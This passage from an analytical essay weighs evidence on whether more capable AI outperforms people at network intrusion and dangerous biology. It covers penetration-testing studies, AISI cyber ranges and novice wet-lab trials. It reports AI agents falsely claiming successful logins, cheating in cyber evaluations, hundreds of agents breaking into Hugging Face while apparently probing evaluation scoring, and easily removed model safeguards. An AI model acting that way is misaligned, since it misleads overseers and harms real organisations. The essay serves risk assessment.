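Scoring only the steps can mislead too, because an agent that usually completes each step may still fail most attempts at the whole task. When researchers test a step separately, they also have to set up its starting conditions, so the agent doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. They should therefore score attempts at the whole task as well, even if few succeed.

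### Passing and failing a proxy

METR listed ways in which the tasks in its original suite differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes them. A computer can score the tasks, they involve no other agents, few require the AI to economise on limited resources, and very few penalise mistakes. Attacking a defended network is different in most of these respects. The defenders are other agents, and one mistake may end the attack.

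Work inside AI companies gives some idea of how much such differences matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that the horizon for 80% success on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Projections from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and by some estimates a specialist may be up to ten times as fast, but a large gap remains after accounting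 for this.

Tasks that require judgement are another weak point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. One task asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An exercise with a checkable answer may therefore overestimate how well a model would do at a crime that requires deciding what is worth stealing.

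Failing an easier test that requires the same skills as the real task is strong evidence that a model can't do the real task. Passing is weaker evidence that it can, because a pass rules out only some of the reasons the model might fail at the real task. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model can do the real task. They give it an easier test that 95% of models capable of the real task would pass, as would 50% of those that aren't. If the model passes, the chance that it can do the real task rises to 32%. If it fails, the chance falls to about 2%.

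That calculation assumes good elicitation. Suppose careless testing causes 40% of the models that should pass the proxy to fail it. A pass still raises the chance to 32%, but a fail now lowers it only to 13%, because the tester may be at fault. A fail can also be weak evidence when the proxy is very difficult. If the simulated network is better defended than most real ones, a model that gets through can probably get through many real ones too, but a model that fails might still succeed against a small firm.

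### Results for and against the claim

To find out whether intelligence helps an AI on the network task, researchers have to compare several models of differing general ability under the same conditions. Showing that one AI beats every human group isn't enough, because programs that nobody would call intelligent can also beat people. A simple program that tries millions of passwords, for example, is better than any person at guessing them.

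The claim gains support if more capable models succeed more often at the whole task, even above the level of the best human team. There is a similar pattern in software. Naam notes that among the models in METR's sample, a doubling of the 80% horizon went with about five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. But the newer models may have had more training on this kind of work, so the pattern could come partly from practice. The evidence would be stronger if a model did well at a harmful task that its training hadn't covered.

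If abler models do no better than weaker ones, the result counts against the claim, provided that the task left room for improvement, the researchers ran enough attempts, and elicitation was equally good for all the models. If all the models stop at the same step, examining that step should show why. For example, it may require a password that nobody can guess. If the abler models complete more of the early steps but get the file out no more often, intelligence helps with parts of the task without making the theft more likely to succeed.

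## Do AI systems break into computer networks better than people do?

Breaking into a computer network is one of the easiest harmful tasks on which to compare people with AI. The work is mostly mental, such as reading, guessing, and writing and testing code. The tools are software, so a person and an AI system can start from identical machines. A failed attempt in a test has few consequences, and anyone can check whether the intruder took control of the target. Most intrusions go through the same general stages. The attacker finds out what is on the network, gets into a first machine, gains more permissions, moves on to other machines and reaches the data or controls it was after, ideally without being detected.

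People who say that AI is better at breaking into networks may mean that it does an expert's job faster or more cheaply, that it is as good as the best experts, or that it can get into networks no expert could. These claims need different evidence. An AI that broke into a thousand badly run networks overnight would have worked faster than any person, but an ordinary professional might have broken into any one of them in an afternoon.

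### Ten professionals on a university network

Penetration testers break into networks with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them with several AI agents on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The testers and the agents all worked from the same kind of virtual machine. Each tester received $2,000 and had about ten hours of working time within four days.

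The researchers built one of the harnesses, ARTEMIS, themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate component checks their findings before submitting them. Up to eight of these other models worked at once in this study. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for the damage an attacker could do with it. The table shows some of the results.

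| Entrant | Place | Score | Findings submitted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 90.0 | 8 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
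| CyAgent, an older harness, with GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

The second place and the cost of $18 an hour mentioned in the abstract belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about what an average American penetration tester earns. The $18 version cost less than a third as much and came seventh, with results like a middling professional's.

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the points. If they had counted only damage, ARTEMIS would still have come second, and the overall winner would have dropped to fourth. If they had counted only difficulty, ARTEMIS would have come third.

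ARTEMIS also made more false reports than people did. The better version submitted two and the GPT-5 version five, while eight of the ten professionals submitted none. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when the site had sent it back to the login page. False reports waste a client's time, but they matter less to an attacker, who can try another way in when one fails. They would matter more on a closely watched network, where each failed attempt might alert someone.

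Together, the ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, while the better version of ARTEMIS found nine. Most of the 49 appeared in only one or two people's reports, so a team would have found many more than any one of its members. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could also have run ARTEMIS ten times, but they didn't test how many new vulnerabilities each extra run would find.

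Some of the differences had more to do with tools than with thinking. ARTEMIS missed a serious weakness that eight of the professionals found through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could hardly use. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals got into. The professionals gave up when their browsers wouldn't load the server's page, while ARTEMIS used text commands instead. The professionals could presumably have done the same, so the task was not beyond human ability.

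The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. A typical penetration test lasts one or two weeks, which would have given the human testers time to follow up more leads. The ten professionals were volunteers, so they may not have been typical of the profession, let alone the best in it. The main reason to expect a different result today is that the models in ARTEMIS were all from 2025.

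### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts.

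AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in six of ten attempts, as AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The new Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per version are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on the second range makes luck a less likely explanation.

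In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability can also make a big difference to the result. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes three times in ten then has a success rate per step of

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

and a model that finishes six times in ten has a rate of about 0.984. A rise of two percentage points on each step is thus enough to double the number of successful attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can retry some of them, but the calculation shows why a range can look safe for a long time and then fall quite suddenly.

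The Last Ones was an easy target in several respects. The models started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. It lacked much of the security software that companies use, and the models lost nothing by setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. The human figure is only an estimate of time, not a success rate, so we can't tell whether an expert with 20 hours would finish more or less often than Mythos.

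### Shorter tasks and the trend

AISI also tests models on shorter exercises, in which they have to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It uses the results to calculate time horizons, much as METR does for software. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on exercises that take a human expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos succeeded every time on all six exercises that take an expert eight hours or more, even though AISI had limited how much text it could process. AISI expects models to do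 even better with larger computing budgets.

These exercises have a better human baseline than the ranges because AISI timed experts on more than a third of them. It relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest, the only ones still hard enough to be informative. An even bigger problem is that a model can't score above 100%, so once Mythos completes every long exercise, AISI can't use the collection to tell whether the next model is slightly or vastly better.

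### A network with no planted way in

AISI deliberately built a route to the goal into The Last Ones, but not into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

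In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
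| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get twelve in a row about one time in 20. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

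This is among the best evidence so far that a generally more capable model is better at a harmful task. The Astra models are general-purpose systems, they faced the same network as their predecessor, and AISI measured the whole task. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This looks more like general learning and reasoning than recalling a known trick. However, some of the improvement may come from extra training on this kind of work.

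The range was again easier than AISI intended, because a setup error gave the models too much access at the start and let them skip breaking in from outside. Cheating is another possible concern, since AISI had reported in July that it found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, didn't rely on cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also noted that many real networks may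 be less secure than the simulated one. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

### Avoiding notice

The absence of defenders would matter less if more capable models were also better at staying hidden. The security company Irregular tested this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted three kinds of short challenges.

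| Kind of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The newer model reached the maximum in the first two rows, where there was little room for improvement, but hardly improved in the third, where there was a lot. This is slight evidence against the idea that a more intelligent agent is better at everything an attack requires. It may be because a model usually gets immediate feedback on whether its code works, but may never get any on what a defender noticed, so it has less chance to learn or correct itself.

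GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% also contrasts sharply with its complete failure on Zero Energy. The tests came from different organisations and the challenges were certainly not equally hard, but the contrast is consistent with the way a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long chain of steps.

Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was nevertheless the first model OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cyber capability. OpenAI defines this category by what a model can do without human intervention, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems. A model doesn't have to outperform people to qualify, so the category doesn't establish whether Astra does.

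### Novices with AI

There is far less evidence on how much AI helps people who know little about hacking. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied how AI agents help novices with capture-the-flag contests, hacking exercises where the player must find a hidden piece of text. The agents made it easier to get started by giving an overview of the problem and suggesting how to organise the work. They also raised problems of trust and dependence. This was a small case study, not a controlled trial, so we can't tell from it how many more novices would succeed with AI than without it.

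AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, but its results allow a rough inference. AISI gave the models only an objective, which a novice could presumably type in too. If a model succeeds nearly every time on its own, a novice who leaves it alone should succeed nearly as often. A novice who interferes might do worse, as people seem to have done in Zhang and colleagues' biology tests.

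This inference applies only to a novice who already has some access to the target and has the model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off. People outside OpenAI don't normally have that version of Astra. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A novice's uplift in hacking may therefore depend increasingly on which model the novice can get, and less on what the novice can learn from it.

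### Attacks on real organisations

Outside tests, attackers face real defenders, but researchers can't control the conditions and usually learn about only some of the attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

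That percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, not how skilled it was. People chose the targets and supervised the AI, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations they would have broken into without it. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, much as ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful. Anthropic's account is therefore good evidence that skilled attackers find AI worth using, but it provides little evidence that the AI was better than they were.

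People played a much smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the company's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so earlier models were capable of such an attack.

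One objection to the tests doesn't apply to this incident, because Hugging Face was a real company with its own security. The incident also shows that an AI attacker can immediately get help from several hundred other agents, which a human expert can't easily do. But we can't judge from it how good each agent was. Seven hundred human professionals might have broken in too, perhaps faster, and one excellent professional might have done it alone.

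More AI-assisted attacks have followed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. In November 2026, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The rise is probably real, though victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI. An attack counts as AI-assisted whether the AI wrote one convincing email or carried out the whole intrusion.

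Most attackers don't need exceptional skill. According to the NCSC's annual report, summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. If an organisation has left an old system exposed, even a mediocre attacker can get in. The attacker who can check the most organisations has the advantage, and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) the NCSC accordingly expects AI to increase mainly the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks.

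### Cheaper than experts, or better than any of them?

The evidence that AI is cheaper is strong. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, which would pay for less than three hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is a much easier network. To match the AI's cost, human experts would have to break into the harder network in about a seventh of the time that the easier one takes. Professionals in poorer countries charge less, and an AI that often failed would cost more per success, but neither difference is large enough to make people cheaper.

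Speed varies more. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes on an exercise in working out how a program functions, which had taken human experts hours. But on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days, which a good human team might have matched. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours, and just over five in its fastest run, so the models' advantage in speed may be growing.

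Whether AI equals the best experts is less certain. ARTEMIS, using models from 2025, beat nine of ten professionals. Since then, models have gone from completing half of The Last Ones to solving a far harder range every time, so an AI agent would probably come first if Lin and colleagues repeated their study today. But it would be competing against ten people who had ten hours each. The best attackers work in teams for weeks or months, and on a defended network they have to stay hidden, a skill in which Irregular found almost no improvement.

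The boldest claim, that AI can break into networks no expert could, has the least support. Zero Energy comes closest to supporting it, because experts designed and reviewed the network and AISI expected it to hold out for longer. But designing a network is a different job from attacking one, and AISI's prediction was about models, not people. Similarly, when an AI finds a flaw that has been in a program for years, this doesn't show that experts couldn't have found it, because they may not have looked very hard.

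A large enough advantage in speed could still have the same effect as an ability that people lack. If a company repairs a newly discovered weakness within three days, an attacker who can exploit it in an hour has time to get in, but an expert who needs a week does not. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair such weaknesses within hours, which would leave attackers even less time.

AISI could test the claim directly by paying a team of leading penetration testers to attack Zero Energy from the same starting point, with several weeks to try and a large reward for success. If they failed, GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all 12 of its attempts would be good evidence of an ability beyond the human range. If they got in within a few days, the models' advantage on that network would mainly be lower cost.

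## How much does AI add to dangerous biological work?

Making a biological weapon takes physical materials, a place to work and practical skill, whereas a person can break into a network from a desk. AI could help someone answer questions and plan, design things on a computer, or do laboratory work. Researchers have found large benefits in written tests and strong results in computational design, but only a small and uncertain benefit in laboratory work.

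All of this evidence comes from proxy tasks, and even perfect results on them would leave much of an attack untested. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the cult had trained scientists.

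### Troubleshooting on paper

Much of the worry about AI and biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. Its 322 questions cover laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The best AI model at the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

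The scoring is strict, which helps explain why experts averaged only 22%. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone who guesses at random gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. If every question had six statements, a person who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a person who judged 91% correctly would score about 57%. A large gap in scores can therefore come from a fairly small gap in accuracy on individual statements.

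Zhang and colleagues gave this test and several others to novices. Some had AI models from 2025, and the rest had only the internet. On the virology test, novices scored 5% with only the internet and 28% with AI. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, they scored 10% with only the internet and 41% with AI.

Later models do even better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on newer versions of these tests. The table shows the best of their scores next to the earlier results.

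| Test | Novices with AI, 2025 | Experts without AI | Best open-weight model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 22% | 56% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 33% | 59% |

The test versions aren't identical. For example, the open-weight models took only the virology questions that don't need images, although experts scored about the same on those (21%). Small differences between columns therefore mean little, but the gap between the experts and the 2026 models is far too large to come from differences between versions.

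Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate overall as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. On a task that novices already get right half the time, the same odds ratio would raise their accuracy only to 81%, which is much less than a fourfold improvement.

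### Why novices did worse than the AI

The AI often scored higher alone than novices did with its help, which is odd if a novice can copy its answer. Most of the novices (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half felt unsure when different models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Checking helps only people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which these novices often couldn't do.

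The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Novices with AI scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. This might show that people can improve on the model's answers when a problem is unfamiliar to it. But the result is less convincing because a few participants found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

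The benefit of AI also disappeared on the long virology task for which all the novices had the key paper. They scored 58% with the internet and 53% with AI, so much of AI's help may come from finding the right information.

People who know more biology may benefit too. Anthropic reports a trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in which 33 biologists with PhD-level training worked on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Their average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully viable. OpenAI ran a planning trial in 2024 with the much weaker GPT-4. The average gain in accuracy was larger for experts (0.88 on a ten-point scale) than for students (0.25), but neither gain was statistically significant. Experts start with better plans, so they have less to gain, but they can also ask better questions and notice bad answers. Either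 effect could be larger, depending on the task.

### Do abler models do better?

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 suggests that more capable models know more about dangerous biology. But the order of the models in 2026 depends on the test. Kimi K3 came first on general molecular biology and on a test of advanced biological reasoning, but scored about 50% on the virology test, behind GLM-5.2's 56%. The virology test has only 107 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, and Kimi K3's lower score may be due to chance. The result also fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that AI ability varies a lot from one area to the next.

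In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in these tests no longer reveal much about the newest models. Recent gains are mostly in the difficult tasks, the ones researchers expect to matter for real risks. A rising average score may therefore understate how much the models have improved, because it includes many easy questions that older models could already answer.

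The best open-weight model scored at least close to the latest models in the Hindustan Times account, which got 55 to 61% on the virology test. This matters because a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and watch for suspicious users, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and easy. About 90% of Zhang and colleagues' novices gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards on the models they used. The models may sometimes have refused, but this suggests that refusals were a minor obstacle.

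### Design on a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and biologists on practical computational tasks, which require more than knowing the right answer to a question. One task was to design short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer piece. Another was to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces.

The biologists had a PhD or similar experience, could write code, and had up to five hours for each job. They averaged 33% on the design job and 20% on the robot job. Every AI model in the study beat the median biologist on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot job. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the design job, but that score leaves out the attempts it refused, which were more than half.

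The human baseline is small, with 12 people on one task and nine on the other, and some of them failed because of programming errors. A biologist who can't write the code may know how to do the experiment by hand. The comparison is therefore better evidence about people who have to turn biology into software than about biologists in general.

AI helps novices a great deal with this kind of work. On the design job, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 17% with the internet and 78% with AI, which is more than double the score of Liu and colleagues' experts without AI. Reflection AI found that 11 of its 13 models solved all ten design problems at least once in three attempts. Three of the models succeeded every time, so their scores on this job no longer distinguish them. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that specialised biological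 models can attempt more ambitious designs, including whole viruses that infect only bacteria, but that only 16 of 285 such designs worked.

A program that checks a design can't show whether it would work in a laboratory, so Liu and colleagues ran the robot task in one, using an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant set out the materials, sent the model pictures of the robot and passed on any error messages. The model usually corrected each error on the first try, and all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

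Three successes in three attempts suggest the method works but don't show that it is reliable, because a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about one time in 20. The experimenters also used a commercial kit for a standard procedure, in a laboratory that already had the robot. Even so, the experiments show one way around a lack of manual skill. If a robot can do the pipetting, a person with poor technique may need access to a robot more than they need weeks of practice.

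### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people who have to do the work themselves. Their trial, run by the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025, is the largest of its kind. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practical experience with the relevant techniques. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

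The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of their five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, gave them no training except in safety and in using AI, and let them choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

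Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses predictions by experts and practised forecasters, who expected 27% with AI and 12% without. If AI had raised the success rate to 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

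The trial therefore rules out a large rise in the number of novices who finish, but it doesn't rule out a doubling from a low starting point. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

Results on the separate tasks were a little more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55% succeeded. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a greater share of the AI group completed each step except finishing the DNA assembly.

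Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance would have been.

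The same model's estimate of the gain for the whole core sequence was 1.3 times (0.69 to 2.35), slightly below the average gain of 1.4 times on each task. If the three core tasks were independent, a gain of 1.4 times on each would make the chance of completing all of them about 2.7 times as high (1.4³). But people who do well at one task probably tend to do well at the others, and AI may help less with the harder ones, so multiplying the gains exaggerates the effect.

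The trial also provides a little evidence that more intelligent novices do better at lab work. In the group without AI, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95 for each unit of the score. The odds ratio in the AI group was almost the same, at 1.84, but narrowly missed statistical significance. There is no sign that AI reduced the advantage of higher scorers. However, this was one of several exploratory comparisons on a single task, so it needs repeating.

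### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A later analysis suggests that many of the failures began before anyone touched the equipment, so the difficulty of learning laboratory technique from a chatbot may only partly explain the disappointing result. Both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation, since a video can show how to hold an instrument.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's attempts to assemble DNA. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to pick the right components from a collection and choose a suitable method for joining them. Hong and colleagues had found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

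But many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to find out what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
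| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | 41% |

Altogether, 48 people requested materials and failed. On the first count, 44 of them failed because of the laboratory work. On the second, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilful they were, and only 17 had a workable plan. The transcripts show that the AI models often gave wrong advice, which helps explain the bad plans. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

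If this is right, a better model could help without teaching anyone hands-on lab skills. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the group, twice the actual 16%.

The 41% may be too high, though. People who chose the right components may also have been more careful or more able, and therefore better at lab work. If the 31 people with bad plans had been given good ones but succeeded only half as often as those who chose correctly, the whole group's success rate would have been about 24%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that success at the practical step "could be as high as" 41%.

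The recount also doesn't show that AI made people do worse. The two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, so the AI seems to have failed to prevent mistakes people would have made without it. Some participants may have ignored good advice or asked questions too vague for any adviser to answer well. Assembling DNA was also only one part of the core sequence, and a person who succeeded at it still had to produce the virus.

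Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but evidence that a model gives better advice doesn't show that novices will follow it successfully.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). That cost is within the range for developing leading written biology tests (an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another), but those tests are much quicker to repeat with a new model. Researchers would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 32% in DNA assembly.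 At the same cost per person, that trial would cost about $2.7 million, and newer models would probably be available before the results were published.

### How hard is laboratory skill to learn?

An older argument about tacit knowledge underlies the one about the trial. In her history of weapons programmes, Ouagrham-Gormley treats such knowledge as the main obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty.

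Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate that a beginner learns to pipette or keep a workspace sterile in days with supervision and in weeks without. Learning to follow a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological harm requires only the basic skills. They point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, and to amateurs who grow gene-edited bacteria at home.

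Most of those graduates learned from teachers who corrected their mistakes and supplied everything they needed. Biology courses also attract people who want to learn the subject, and teaching them doesn't show how quickly someone could learn alone and in secret. The claim about the simplest route is harder to judge because nobody should publish the details that would settle it.

The trial provides some evidence for each side. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with growing cells, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it, which supports Jia and colleagues. The failures came mainly in assembling DNA and producing the virus, and, at least in the AI group, many of the assembly failures were planning mistakes. On the other hand, so many people had trouble even measuring small amounts of liquid accurately that the organisers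 added an easier standard on the second day.

Many participants may also have run out of time, whereas a determined attacker could practise for a year. The thirty-nine four-hour sessions add up to about four full working weeks, which is near the short end of Jia and colleagues' estimate for learning to follow a whole procedure.

Researchers disagree partly because they look at different projects. Ouagrham-Gormley studied organisations that wanted usable weapons and had to coordinate many specialists, while Jia and colleagues ask whether one novice could produce a pathogen. A novice might learn enough to produce a pathogen and still be far from able to make a usable weapon.

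### Noticing what has gone wrong

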